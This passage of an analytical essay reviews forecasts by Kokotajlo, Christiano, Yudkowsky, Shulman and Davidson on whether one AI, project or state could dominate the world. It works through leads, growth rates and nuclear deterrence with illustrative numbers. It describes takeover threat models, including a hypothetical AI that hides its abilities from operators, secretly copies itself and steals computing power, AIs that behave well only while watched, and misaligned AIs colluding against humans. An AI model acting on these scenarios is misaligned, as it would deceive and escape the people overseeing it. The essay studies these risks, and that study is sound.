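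Christiano answered, much as Hanson had, that a project that refused to sell its inventions would lack the money to keep up, and would fall behind quickly in a fast-growing world. If the economy doubles every year, a project with a fixed budget has an eighth of its original share of spending after three years. It still has about 59% of its original share after three years if the economy doubles every four years.

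Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on a secret project. Another commenter proposed that a company could sell its AI's services without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. This second idea supports Kokotajlo's case better, because a company can do it without a government's help. Shulman had imagined a secret emulation project selling its emulations' work in a similar way.

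Other projects could also form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they would succeed, since a large coalition has many members who might leak. He also argued that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still win. Counting a coalition as one project makes his 30% easier to justify, because if ten companies and five governments pooled their research, many forecasters would call the result multipolar.

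### If copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo's argument depends on leads staying about as long as they are now while the lead a project needs gets shorter. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase only slightly, because people would still work in much the same kinds of institutions. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb. He recalled that Britain had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled the designs out. He thought leaks were much harder to prevent across a whole economy than in a single AI project.

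Suppose that dominance normally takes a 30-year lead, or 360 months, that the front-runner has the 49-month lead of the atomic bomb, and that everything then becomes ten times as fast:

| | Actual lead | Lead needed | Share of the lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 49 months | 360 months | 14% |
| Invention and copying both ten times as fast | 4.9 months | 36 months | 14% |
| Only invention ten times as fast | 49 months | 36 months | 136% |

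If copying speeds up as much as invention, the front-runner is no closer to dominance. In a world moving ten times as fast, a one-year lead would be as hard to win as a ten-year lead is today. No country gained a decisive strategic advantage from the Industrial Revolution, so under this assumption there is little reason to expect a faster version to produce one. Kokotajlo's conclusion follows only if copying speeds up much less than invention.

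There are reasons to think espionage would lag somewhat. A spy still needs years to reach a position of trust, and one commenter suggested that a rival might need more than a few months to learn to use stolen code well. Another replied that AI tools would speed up this learning too, and Bostrom had noted that a thief could steal a whole AI at once.

### The mistake that Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo had promised an improved version of the post within two weeks. A few months later, he realised that one of its main arguments was wrong, and by January 2021 he had explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

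He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is how long the rival will take to get as many ideas as the leader has now. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

That is what happens if every project depends only on its own discoveries. If most progress is public, it speeds up every project, so the leader's advantage in time shrinks even if nobody steals or leaks anything.

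Invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 that the rival lacks, which is a one-year lead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own secrets, while the rival gains only the public ones. After a year, the leader is 200 ideas ahead, twice as many as before. But the rival could gain that many in

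200 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.22 years

or about 81 days. The lead has doubled in ideas and fallen from a year to less than three months.

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader does only a small part of the world's research, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Good security does not solve this problem, which is separate from spying.

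The damage it does depends on the size of the speed-up and the share of research kept secret. Suppose dominance takes a lead of 3,000 ideas, or 30 years' worth at the old pace, and the leader starts 100 ahead. The table shows how long the leader would have to hoard its ideas.

| Leader's secret share of its new ideas | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 years | 2.9 years |
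| 30% | 9.7 years | 1 year |

A takeoff of a few years is much too short in the left-hand column and perhaps long enough in the right-hand one. Kokotajlo thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. With these numbers, that is plausible near the top of Christiano's range but not near the bottom. A commenter asked whether the ability to take over depends more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky".

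### Whether he withdrew the 30%

Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong and asked LessWrong not to include the post in its collection of the best posts of 2019. He didn't mention the 30% credence or give a new one. The "30%" in his review is the share of research in the example above, not a probability.

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. But he no longer assumed that a project that started with such a lead would keep it. In a comment, he said that a soft takeoff could still leave one project able to take over, but that the corrected argument pointed to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion, because it is harder for anyone to stay ahead when progress is spread more widely.

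The argument behind Kokotajlo's 30% no longer supports it, so the figure can't be taken as his view after January 2021. We can't tell what he would have replaced it with. He said a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because spying might not keep up with AI, but he gave no figure for those periods, so the comparison doesn't give a probability. He gave new odds on related questions in 2023.

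He was also confused after his review, because the corrected model did not fit his reading of history. He thought that power had become more concentrated over time, and that one man could have come to rule the whole world in the twentieth century if events had gone slightly differently. He suggested that he and Christiano might have been talking past each other about companies. Christiano doubted that a company could beat a major power in a war. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that had been taken over by its own AIs and then took over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective.

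By then he was also paying less attention to whether one project could dominate. The disaster he found most plausible was many powerful AI systems joining together to overthrow the existing order. Whether this takeover left the world with one dominant actor would depend on how long the AIs stayed united.

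## 2021 to 2025: what Christiano, Yudkowsky, Shulman and Kokotajlo said about a single AI

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, and the transcript came out that November. *Takeoff speeds* defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky offered to argue that no such four-year doubling would happen. He called this "massively overdetermined", meaning he thought that each of several reasons was enough to establish it.

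### The world Yudkowsky expected

In Yudkowsky's "mainline" view, the world economy grows by about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" and an AI turns the world into paperclips, a stock example of a goal no human shares. People never see annual growth of 30%, let alone 3,000%. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test only if an AI's consumption of the solar system counts as economic output.

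Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI would come first and would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky answered that two systems can share nearly all their ideas and still differ enormously in what they can do. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI methods, but it broke the trend in computer Go. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment.

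He also thought that a small gain in ability could completely change how an AI behaves. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well, because its operators would otherwise catch it, but one that was sure it could hide everything would try to take over. Even if the second AI came only two hours after the first, its operators would see good behaviour until the takeover began.

Yudkowsky didn't expect economic growth to give any warning either. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and he blamed bureaucracy for the rest of the delay, so he thought an AI that did the job in an hour would make little difference. He expected AI to have little effect on growth until it was powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy.

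To show how a jump might happen, Yudkowsky imagined a company that uses an AI to help build smaller AIs and then sets it to work on itself. The new version is much better at building AIs, so the staff give it ten times as much computing time. It builds something with more general intelligence, which realises it needs to hide its abilities from people. That AI secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy steals computing power until it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible story and that his view didn't depend on it.

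These arguments give a reason to expect a surprise, but not by themselves a reason to expect only one AI. If a rival company's AI crosses the same threshold a week later, whether one AI wins depends on whether the first can disable the second within that week. An AI that can kill everyone in three seconds presumably could. Someone who accepts the threshold argument but expects an attack to take months could still expect several AIs to be involved.

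### Christiano's 30% and 10% to 20%

In an online discussion of the exchange, Christiano gave about 30% to a fast takeoff by his own test, and "maybe 10-20%" to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined. He told a critic who had questioned his confidence in gradual progress that the future could be strange in many particular ways, and that he couldn't avoid giving most of them probabilities this low.

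The critic had argued that Christiano's forecast depends on how broadly one defines a field. Christiano expects steady progress in fields where many people work, such as AI. But if a small team invented a technique that nobody else was working on, someone could say afterwards that the technique was an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in fields that matter a lot, people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. He thought that technologies that seem to come from nowhere mostly come from large private projects that have kept quiet about their work, and that even this was becoming rare.

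Another reader pointed out that the most successful startups become billion-dollar companies within a few years, but that as of 2021 none had reached a trillion dollars in less than a decade. A project whose output rivalled that of the rest of the world would have to be larger still. The reader conceded that a small team with a promising result might attract so much money that it stopped being small, but added that this wouldn't make the result any easier to predict. If so, AI could surprise everyone without a local takeoff, because the winner would already be a huge project when it pulled ahead.

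Christiano had meant his test to describe a change more abrupt than any in economic history. Readers pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one dataset, roughly around the agricultural revolution, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the data. The precedents make a fast takeoff seem a little less extraordinary, but those doublings took centuries or more, so they are poor evidence about who would win a race that lasts a year.

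Neither of Christiano's figures is the probability that one actor ends up dominant. To calculate that from his 30% chance of fast takeoff, we would also need the chance that one actor becomes dominant if takeoff is fast, and the chance if it isn't. With invented values of 80% and 10%, the total is 31%. With 30% and 2%, it is about 10%.

The 10% to 20% estimate also doesn't tell us how likely a single winner is overall. One AI probably wins in most versions of Yudkowsky's world, but Christiano didn't say how often, or how likely a single winner is outside that world.

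In the same reply, he came closer to giving a probability of one dominant actor. He said that 10% to 20% was similar to what he gave several other strange possibilities, including a singleton that stops economic growth before output ever doubles in four years. This might be a world government that restricts AI, or an AI that takes over early. This is a rough estimate for a form of event (a), with no indication of who the singleton would be. It covers only singletons that stop growth, so his probability for a singleton of any kind should be higher.

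That world has neither a fast nor a slow takeoff, because output never grows quickly enough for either. Christiano also gave a similar probability to there being no singularity (no explosive change) at all. If each of these outcomes has a 10% to 20% chance and a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, then a slow takeoff has a 30% to 50% chance, not 70%.

### What Christiano left unsaid about takeover

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that powerful AI systems have a "good chance" of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. He used the plural and didn't say whether the systems would be united. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described AI systems that think very quickly, know their fields better than people do and are "very numerous".

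In a list of probabilities from 2023, Christiano gave AI takeover a 22% chance. He divided this into 15% for takeover by AIs that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AIs that those AIs build. He didn't specify in the list how many AIs would be in control, so his probability of takeover by a single AI could be anything from 0% to 22%. The 22% doesn't include cases where a state uses obedient AIs to rule the world.

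### How sure Yudkowsky is

Yudkowsky gave no percentages in the 2021 chat, but he thought a good outcome was unlikely. He said that if operators see warning signs and stop to make their AI safe, "they will not be able to align it". If they then decide not to go ahead, he said, "somebody else will proceed anyways to destroy the world".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same claim in its title. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), takes them to believe that building a superintelligence would almost certainly lead to destruction. He agrees that the chance of extinction is significant but doubts that it is nearly certain, partly because people might be able to design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and "multilateral".

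The title claim is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. In a passage introducing *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Soares put the chance of AGI, the first step toward this, at around 85% by 2070, as of 2021. Multiplying that by a near-certainty of extinction would give a very high probability of disaster, but not the probability that one AI ends up dominant.

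We can't infer a probability range from "mainline" either, because a person's most likely scenario can have a probability well below 50%. We can say only that Yudkowsky treats a takeover by one AI as the standard case and expects humans to lose even if there are several AIs.

### Why several AIs might act as one

The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* proposes creating many different AIs that would keep each other in check, as the branches of government do under the US constitution. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals and thought they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argued that superintelligences could tell which promises to trust by reasoning about each other's code. Humans couldn't do this reliably, so they couldn't join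 the agreements.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to both, describes how the two pictures can be true at once. The AIs might deal with each other voluntarily and with proper checks and balances, while acting toward humans like an unrestrained government.

A simple bargain shows when AIs would leave humans out. Suppose that the AIs can get 100 units of resources without human help and 101 with it. They gain from including humans only if humans accept less than

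101 − 100 = 1 unit

Now suppose that they still need people to run power stations and chip factories, and could get only 40 units alone. They would gain from any deal that gave humans less than

101 − 40 = 61 units

The numbers are invented, but the argument is much stronger once AIs and robots already do nearly all the work. Before that, an AI might do better by making a deal with humans against its rivals.

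AIs may not need to inspect each other's code to cooperate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from the idea that superintelligences will learn similar ways of making decisions. Each could then predict the others much better than a human could, just as you could predict an identical copy of yourself better than a stranger could. In a sense, an AI that decided to cooperate would be choosing for all of them, because the same reasoning would lead the others to the same decision.

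This works best if the AIs are in similar positions. An AI with 70% of the world's computers might reason exactly like one with 5% and still decide differently, since it has more to gain from fighting. Being predictable also doesn't make an AI cooperative, because two AIs that can each foresee the other's betrayal will not trust each other.

It is also unclear whether AIs with different owners could inspect each other. Companies keep their models secret from competitors but can test their own extensively, so at first a company may understand its AI better than a competitor's AI does. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AGIs might fail to cooperate, but he was asking about superintelligences.

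Some of the AIs might also side with humans. If each of 20 AIs had an independent 10% chance of wanting what its makers intended, the chance that at least one of them did would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar training methods. A flaw in the standard method could affect all 20 AIs at once. An alliance against humans is therefore most plausible if the AIs have all gone wrong for the same reason.

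*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions whether powerful agents usually try to subjugate or eliminate others. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, in which groups of powerful agents can settle into other stable arrangements. But stability among the powerful doesn't protect anyone much weaker. People and institutions limit each other's power, and no single human has conquered the world, but chimpanzees still can't control what happens to their forests. In the same way, a hundred fiercely competing AIs could take control from humanity without any agreement among them and without anyone becoming dominant.

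### Whether the book still needs a local takeoff

Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book's conclusions depend on a fast takeoff and on a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. The book says that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier answered that if AI improves continuously, people will get more than one shot, because they can learn from AIs that are almost as capable.

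She noted that fast takeoff gets only two sentences in the book's introduction, even though it plays a major part in the fictional takeover in chapters seven to nine. She also thought recent AI progress had been fast but fairly predictable. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but she thought it had spent plenty of time in between.

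Responding to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he did not think his arguments depended on a fast takeoff, and another reviewer agreed. On this view, the "one shot" comes with the first superintelligence able to take over the world. People may learn something from a weaker AI that tries and fails, but that gives them no experience of an AI that would succeed, even if progress up to that point has been slow.

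One reader replied that a single system may never take over. He expected successive waves of AI to take on more and more control, with chances to correct course along the way. The reviewer's answer doesn't address this, because the reviewer assumed there would be an identifiable first attempt that could succeed.

A takeoff can be fast without being local. If ten companies' AIs all went from human-level to superhuman in the same month, people would have very little time to learn from mistakes, but no project would be far ahead. "One shot" would still be roughly right if the ten AIs then joined forces, but wrong if they stayed divided and some of them helped humans catch the others.

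Yudkowsky's argument for extinction doesn't require a local takeoff, but without one it relies more on AIs acting together or jointly crowding humans out. The more it relies on many AIs, the less we can infer from his confidence in it about the probability of a single dominant AI.

### Shulman's odds on takeover

Later in September 2021, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about how much the economy would change before superintelligence (*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*). Shulman didn't accept that regulation would block AI's economic gains, because companies could use AI in factories, warehouses, restaurants and software development without much interference. But he thought broadly human-level AGI meant an "intelligence explosion/end of the world in less than a year". A change that fast would give rivals little time to catch up, though the outcome would also depend on how far behind they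 started.

When asked what would convince him that he was in Yudkowsky's world, Shulman described a sudden fall in AI error rates on programming tasks or problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The fall would have to come from one group's discovery rather than from more computing power, and the discovery would need to have a much bigger effect than the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. This is a useful test for a local takeoff because a project would probably need such a discovery to get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were more likely on his view but did not predict them for the next three years in particular.

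In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said he might put the probability of AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, and that in the 2000s he might have said 10%. He meant a takeover in which AIs overthrow the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook". He excluded futures in which people willingly share society with AIs, and those in which emulations or genetically changed humans make up most of the population.

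The estimate rose mainly because he had hoped there would be 40 or 50 years to prepare, and things were moving much faster. He didn't put it higher because he thought AIs would find it very hard to conspire. During training, they would constantly have to give whatever answers human evaluators rated best, including good plans for stopping an AI rebellion. No human conspirators have had to succeed under such conditions. He also hoped that people could use early AIs to help make later ones safe.

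He did not divide the 20% to 25% between a single AI and several, so, like Christiano's 22%, it is only an upper limit on the probability of forcible takeover by one AI. In the interview, he described AIs competing over when to strike, since some might prefer to act before a newer generation replaced them. He also considered many AI factions that were bad at coordinating and might hold back because a war would hurt them and help bystanders.

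Shulman was not confident that this restraint would last. An AI may not care whether a particular copy of it survives, as long as other copies do. If it had hidden facilities that could rebuild industry from scratch, it might accept a war that destroyed nearly everything else. A world of many AIs could therefore become a world with one, though he gave no probability for this.

Two 80,000 Hours interviews with Shulman from 2024 are more about humans who use AI to gain power. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes countries that delay adopting AI and end up facing rivals with economies up to a thousand times larger. In the second interview, Shulman warned that when security forces consist largely of machines, democracy depends on whom the machines obey. He gave no odds with these warnings, which concern event (d) and coups. His 20% to 25% doesn't cover either,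 because humans would still be in charge.

### Kokotajlo's "not more than 80%"

In an online comment from about 2023, Kokotajlo replied to someone who thought his estimate for the length of takeoff left enough time for several groups to compete. Kokotajlo said it was plausible that there would be several competing groups rather than a singleton AI, "though not more than 80% plausible", which leaves at least 20% for a single AI if takeoff happens. He added that he could easily imagine there being just one.

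The 20% is a minimum, so his best guess could have been 25% or 50%. It also refers to a different event from his 2019 figure of 30%, which was for whether a project could take over after a soft takeoff. We therefore can't use the two figures to measure a change in his view.

He expected competing AIs to settle their conflict peacefully in the end. If that settlement lasted and covered every important matter, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. Suppose that Kokotajlo gave exactly 20% to a single AI and 80% to several groups, and that the groups had an even chance of reaching such a settlement. The probability of a singleton would eventually be

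0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The even chance is invented, but it shows how the same person could give 20% for the period just after takeoff and 60% for the long run.

Readers have disagreed for a similar reason about *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Collier says its proponents expect several competing AIs that slowly become more capable over years. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) cites it as an example of writing that assumes a singleton, because the leading American company's AI either takes over the world or merges with its Chinese rival. Both can be right, since Collier is describing the years before the takeover and the essay is describing the ending.

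In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called AI takeover and human extinction the default outcome. He gave roughly 25% to 30% to a good future, in which countries coordinate, check each other's computer hardware and decide democratically what values the AIs should have. The other 70% to 75% can't be his probability of a single ruling AI, because the interview's introduction describes a world in which a "handful" of superintelligent AIs control everything.

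### Testing the comparison with colonialism

Kokotajlo thought competing AIs were very likely to coordinate to disempower humans. To humans, he thought, it would be as if there were one AI, even if the AIs fought among themselves. He compared them to the colonial powers, which conquered much of the world while constantly fighting each other.

History supports part of this. European rivals sometimes divided territory by agreement, as Spain and Portugal did in 1494 and a larger group did at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, with no African representatives present. Even without an agreement, each could conquer different places. So rivalry among strong powers did not guarantee that weaker ones would be safe.

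But rivalry between the colonial powers sometimes helped the countries they threatened. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, although it lost territory to each. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European powers and defeated Italy in 1896. Neither could have held out against a single united empire, so the colonial powers did not really look like one actor to them. Humans might likewise get help from one AI against another, at least for a while.

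The conquerors also relied on local allies, as the Spaniards did against the Aztecs. Shulman noted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too. The British East India Company allied with some Indian kingdoms against others. These cases are better evidence that divided victims lose than that rival conquerors unite. An AI could exploit similar divisions by offering weapons to a country behind in the race. Shulman added that the AI would need fewer allies if it made each of them much stronger.

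Colonial rivals also remained separate actors. The powers that met in Berlin were at war with each other by 1914, and most of their colonies became independent in the decades after 1945. The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect a lasting settlement among AIs. Kokotajlo would need another reason to expect one, such as AIs' ability to verify promises.

The largest difference is that the Europeans arrived with their own ships, guns and governments, whereas the first powerful AIs will run on computers that people own. People will be able to test them, retrain them or switch them off. That makes it harder for AIs to begin a conquest, though the difference shrinks as people hand factories and armies over to AIs.

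## Since 2021: the odds that one state outgrows or overpowers the rest

Hanson doubted that a tiny AI project could outgrow the whole world. The United States or China would need to grow far less, since each already has territory, an army and a large share of the world's computers. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and would have to double its output relative to the rest of the world's about eight times to reach 99% of the total.

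In 2008, Shulman described a state that uses emulations to take over the world, but more recent writers have worked out two routes to dominance in detail. In the growth route, the leading country attacks no one, but its economy grows until it produces nearly everything. In the military route, AI lets a country defeat even nuclear-armed rivals. Most of the verdicts come from a debate over whether the United States and its allies should win the race to superintelligence or whether states need Cold War-style deterrence. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* urges winning the race, while Dan Hendrycks and other AI researchers proposed deterrence, according to The Washington Times (2025).

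### The growth route

Suppose that two economies start at the same size, and that the leader grows by a fraction g each year and its rival by a fraction h. The leader will be a hundred times larger after

years = ln 100 ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))

If the leader grows by 30% a year and its rival by 3%, this takes

4.605 ÷ 0.233 ≈ 20 years

The table shows how trade, copying and the rival's own growth change the result. All the growth rates are invented.

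| Case | Leader's growth | Rival's growth | Years until the leader is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gains nothing from the leader | 30% | 3% | 20 |
| Trade speeds up the rival | 30% | 15% | 38 |
| The leader stops trading, which slows both | 25% | 3% | 24 |
| The rival copies the leader's technology | 30% | 25% | 117 |
| The rival builds equally good AI itself | 30% | 30% | Never |

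A leader that cares only about its share of the world economy does better by giving up trade, even though this makes it poorer at first. Copying delays the leader far more than trade does. Faster growth shortens the wait. If the leader's economy doubles every year and its rival's still grows by 3%, the wait is about seven years.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained in 2025 why the leader might keep growing faster. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. In his simplest model, every country's output follows

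Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is the same for everyone. A country's growth rate is k times its output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a while. Davidson also noted that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The leader can pull away even if both countries follow the same path. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. Suppose that it stays 14 years ahead while growth speeds up. When output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is

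2⁷ = 128 times larger

As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap widens even though the lag stays the same. If copying cut the lag from 14 years to four, the leader would be only 2² = 4 times as large.

### Trade and the need for half the world economy

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. If the United States stopped trading while it produced 25% of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading with the others.

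He thought the leader in AI might well reach a majority of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. Multiplying American output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, which would give the US about 73% of the total. The same calculation would give China two thirds. But Britain took four centuries and only went from 1% to 8%, so its rise is poor evidence that a country can go from a quarter of world output to a majority in a few years.

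The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thought the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world was for this group to extend its export controls on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind. The winner would then be an alliance, which counts as one dominant actor only if its members stay united on all important matters. Davidson also noted that after the group had outgrown the rest of the world, a majority within it could outgrow the other members, so partners might refuse to start. Bostrom saw a similar problem among conspirators. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

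No country can make advanced computer chips alone. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories need, and a country without access to them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagined that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year. A leading country might accept that setback in return for lasting dominance, or it might reduce its trade gradually.

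### Copying, theft and foreign factories

Davidson found the objection that rivals could copy the leader the hardest to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one published graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to learn how to copy them.

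Even without copying, much of the growth might happen abroad. Superintelligent AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI that could, for example, tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots could build more robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. The American government could prevent this only by blocking very profitable sales. Davidson doubted it would by default, though he thought a small group that had seized power in a coup might.

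A commenter under the Forethought post repeated Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that copying would not speed up as much as invention, so a product would be obsolete by the time German engineers had worked out how it was made. The commenter is evidently Kokotajlo himself, because he refers to *AI 2027* and the post on soft takeoff as his own.

Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. He had imagined rivals with slightly worse AI, while Kokotajlo had imagined rivals with no superintelligence. Davidson then considered a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germany might be too slow to catch up in that case.

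But Davidson expected software improvements to run out eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as America's. If building the new factories and robots still took many years, Germany could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful factories and machines by then. They disagreed mainly about how fast robots could build more robots, which a lead in AI research doesn't determine.

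Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to decline once AIs had replaced a project's human staff, since no employee would know the secrets and no spy could get a job there. Davidson agreed, but he thought technology spread mostly because companies sell products and publish results. A rival that did steal a model would still need enough computers to run it. Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a leader and a follower that compete in AI ability, in use across the economy and in computing infrastructure. In an essay of the same name about the report, he argued that catching up in ability doesn't necessarily close the other gaps. A stolen American model would therefore help China, which has many data centres, more than a country with few.

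Companies that control scarce resources might also slow the leader down. ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AIs could get around this by hacking the company, buying it or paying its suppliers to work for them. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important data on machines that aren't connected to the internet, and that its suppliers had needed many years to make the equipment in its factories. He expected getting around ASML to delay the leader by many months, which matters a lot if the lead is only six months.

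### Sabotage

Davidson set aside military intervention, the most direct response open to other countries, and Kokotajlo assumed that nobody would attack the leader or impose a strong trade embargo. A country that expected to become permanently powerless would have good reason to do both. Its best chance would be early, before the leader's AI could protect the data centres it runs on.

Kokotajlo expected sabotage to help the leader. He thought a superintelligence that expected a rival in six months would look for ways to delay that rival, perhaps with new weapons or political schemes, and would probably find some that worked. Davidson said the strongest argument for Kokotajlo's view was that a leader might keep everyone else from superintelligence for years. But that leader must first reach superintelligence without interference, so the argument doesn't apply to a country whose rivals act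 sooner.

### The military route

A commentary published by LawAI describes a hypothetical country with AGI. The country has millions of combat drones, each flown as well as the best human pilot could fly it, and attacks enemy computers with the equivalent of 100 million brilliant programmers. It might win a conventional war against all other countries combined, but a losing country with nuclear weapons could still destroy the winner's cities.

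To dominate a nuclear power, a state therefore has to remove its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to do this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours:

- destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"
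- disable the systems that its leaders use to order a launch
- build missile defences that can stop whatever it launches.

A first strike requires finding submarines and missile trucks. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to track submarines, and search satellite images for trucks much faster than human analysts. But submarines are very quiet, and radar hardly works in seawater. The defender can also cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or play recordings of submarines underwater. These countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

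The attacker also has to find nearly everything. Suppose that a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and that the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33

At 99.9% for each, the combined chance is about 0.90. These numbers are invented, and the chances wouldn't be independent, because a trick that hides one truck can hide others. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and nobody can rehearse the attack to check the estimate.

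Attacking the launch systems has similar problems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks were the hardest part to assess. Such attacks might at least delay retaliation while the attacker looked for the remaining weapons.

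Missile defences have less than half an hour to pick out warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy said a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Strategists disagree about whether destroying 90% of a rival's nuclear weapons would be useful. Many academics think the remaining 10% would still deter any attack, but American policymakers have long assumed that it matters whether the United States loses two cities or 20. A leader who takes that view might threaten a nuclear rival without being certain of destroying every weapon, which makes the military route easier than the calculation above suggests.

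Lalwani and Winter-Levy thought defenders had the advantage if AI improves gradually, but that a fast takeoff could change this if the attacker turned better AI into a usable advantage before its rivals adapted. Rivals would notice a country filling the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing satellite images it already had. Even then, a president would have to risk the country's cities on an untested AI having found every weapon.

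### Whether wealth can get around nuclear weapons

Winter-Levy also objected to the growth route in an exchange that Davidson posted under the Forethought article. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't force either country to give in on issues that matter greatly to it. He argued that once a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, bargaining depends more on how much risk each side will take than on which is richer.

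Davidson conceded that his post should have dealt with this and gave two replies. He first argued that a country so far ahead economically would eventually have the technology to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. This makes the growth route depend on the military one. He also argued that a country could control civilisation's long-run future without controlling every country on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took the rest of the solar system would have nearly all the resources, even if Russia and North Korea kept their independence.

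The second reply is that a country with 99.9% of the solar system's energy would not have achieved the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition if it still couldn't give orders to North Korea. Russia could also threaten to attack American cities to stop the United States from taking those resources, since most Americans would still live on Earth when the expansion began.

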